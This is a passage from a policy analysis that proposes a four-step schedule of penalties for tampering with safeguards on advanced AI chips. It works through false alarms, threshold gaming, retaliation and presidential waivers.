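A schedule of penalties for tampering could combine the reversed vote with the deadlines that CAATSA lacked, as in the example below. The United States and other countries that supply chips or chipmaking equipment would adopt the schedule together, and each would write it into its own law.

Any two participating governments could send a case to a panel of technical experts, which would have 60 days to publish its finding. For steps 2 to 4, the panel would need two independent kinds of evidence, such as a failed integrity check and a physical examination of a chip. The schedule would cover breaches involving chips with a combined processing performance of 12 million units or more within a year, the threshold BIS already uses for rented computing. Small breaches by the same owner would count together. The penalty would start 30 days after the panel confirmed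 a step, unless a qualified majority of participating governments voted in public to stop it.

| Step | What starts it | Penalty | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips stop reporting or fail a check, and the operator gives no good explanation within 14 days | No new chips for the operator; no panel or vote needed | An inspection finds the safeguards intact |
| 2 | The panel confirms tampering | No chips, repairs or software updates for the operator and its owners | The operator accounts for every chip, restores the safeguards and reports cleanly for six months |
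| 3 | The state blocks inspectors, or does nothing about the operator for 60 days | Suppliers halve chip exports to the country | The state admits inspectors and acts against the operator |
| 4 | Evidence from outside the chips also shows that officials ordered or protected the tampering | No advanced chips or rented computing for the country for at least a year | Suppliers restore access in quarterly stages as inspections succeed |

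Under Step 3, Washington would not have to show that officials ordered the tampering, which is the hardest part of attribution. It would only have to show that they refused an inspection or failed to act on a confirmed case. Beijing could also end the penalty without admitting to anything. Step 4 requires the most evidence because it involves the accusation that Beijing would find hardest to ignore.

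All the penalties involve chips and computing, so the schedule's strength depends on how much a country wants them. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates would lose a great deal at step 3. China would mainly lose rented computing, which the November 2026 rule has already restricted. To deter China, suppliers would have to let it have something worth losing. The strongest chips are the most obvious candidate, but the Overwatch Act would rule them out.

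### False alarms, tests and waivers

Automatic penalties make mistakes more harmful. Suppose there are 1,000 governed data centres and ten of them tamper in a given year. A check that catches 90 per cent of tampering and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest sites would raise about 29 alarms, of which only nine would be genuine. If a second, independent check also caught 90 per cent and wrongly flagged 5 per cent, both checks would flag about nine sites, eight of them correctly. However, the chance of detecting a violator would fall from 90 to 81 per cent. These figures also depend on the two checks failing for different reasons, whereas one faulty software update could cause errors in both. Because false alarms would remain possible, step 1 only pauses sales and ends with an inspection.

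A competitor or a hostile intelligence service could set off an alarm by jamming a data centre's location signal, to bring a penalty on its host. Inspectors would have to distinguish this from the operator's own tampering. The accused state would dispute the evidence in any case, but the panel's published finding would help persuade undecided governments, particularly if some of the panel's experts came from countries outside the American alliances. As snapback showed, states can also accept the facts but deny that the accuser has the right to act, so the agreement would need to specify whether a government that had broken its own promises could still bring a case.

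A rival could also stay under the threshold by altering chips worth 11 million units, waiting for the year to end and starting again. A secret threshold would prevent this, but outsiders could not then see whether governments were keeping their commitment. A longer counting period would be better, though more honest failures would then add up to a breach.

The 30-day wait gives a target time to retaliate first. China could stop issuing magnet licences on the day of the finding and offer to resume if governments voted the penalty down. They would then be voting under the pressure the schedule was meant to remove. Requiring a vote to block the penalty, rather than to approve it, helps because abstentions would no longer count against it. The suppliers could also add a rule that retaliation never pauses the 30-day wait. But if China adopted automatic retaliation of its own, the two sets of rules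 could escalate the dispute several steps without either leader choosing to. The public vote lets governments stop that escalation, but they could also use it to cancel a penalty merely because they fear retaliation.

Waivers raise the same difficulty. Suppose a president could waive the penalty, and that signing and defending the waiver counted as a loss of 4 in the model. *K* would then be 4 however strict the rest of the law was, and the president would punish only if the chance of retaliation were below 55 per cent. But a law without a waiver may not last. Congress began to dismantle the Glenn amendment, which had none, within two months. A waiver that lasted 90 days, came with published reasons and needed a vote of Congress to renew would be harder to abuse than an open-ended one. The president could still avoid the procedure by never sending a case to the panel. Letting two other governments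 send one would close that gap, but Washington would have to accept that allies could make public a breach it preferred to ignore.
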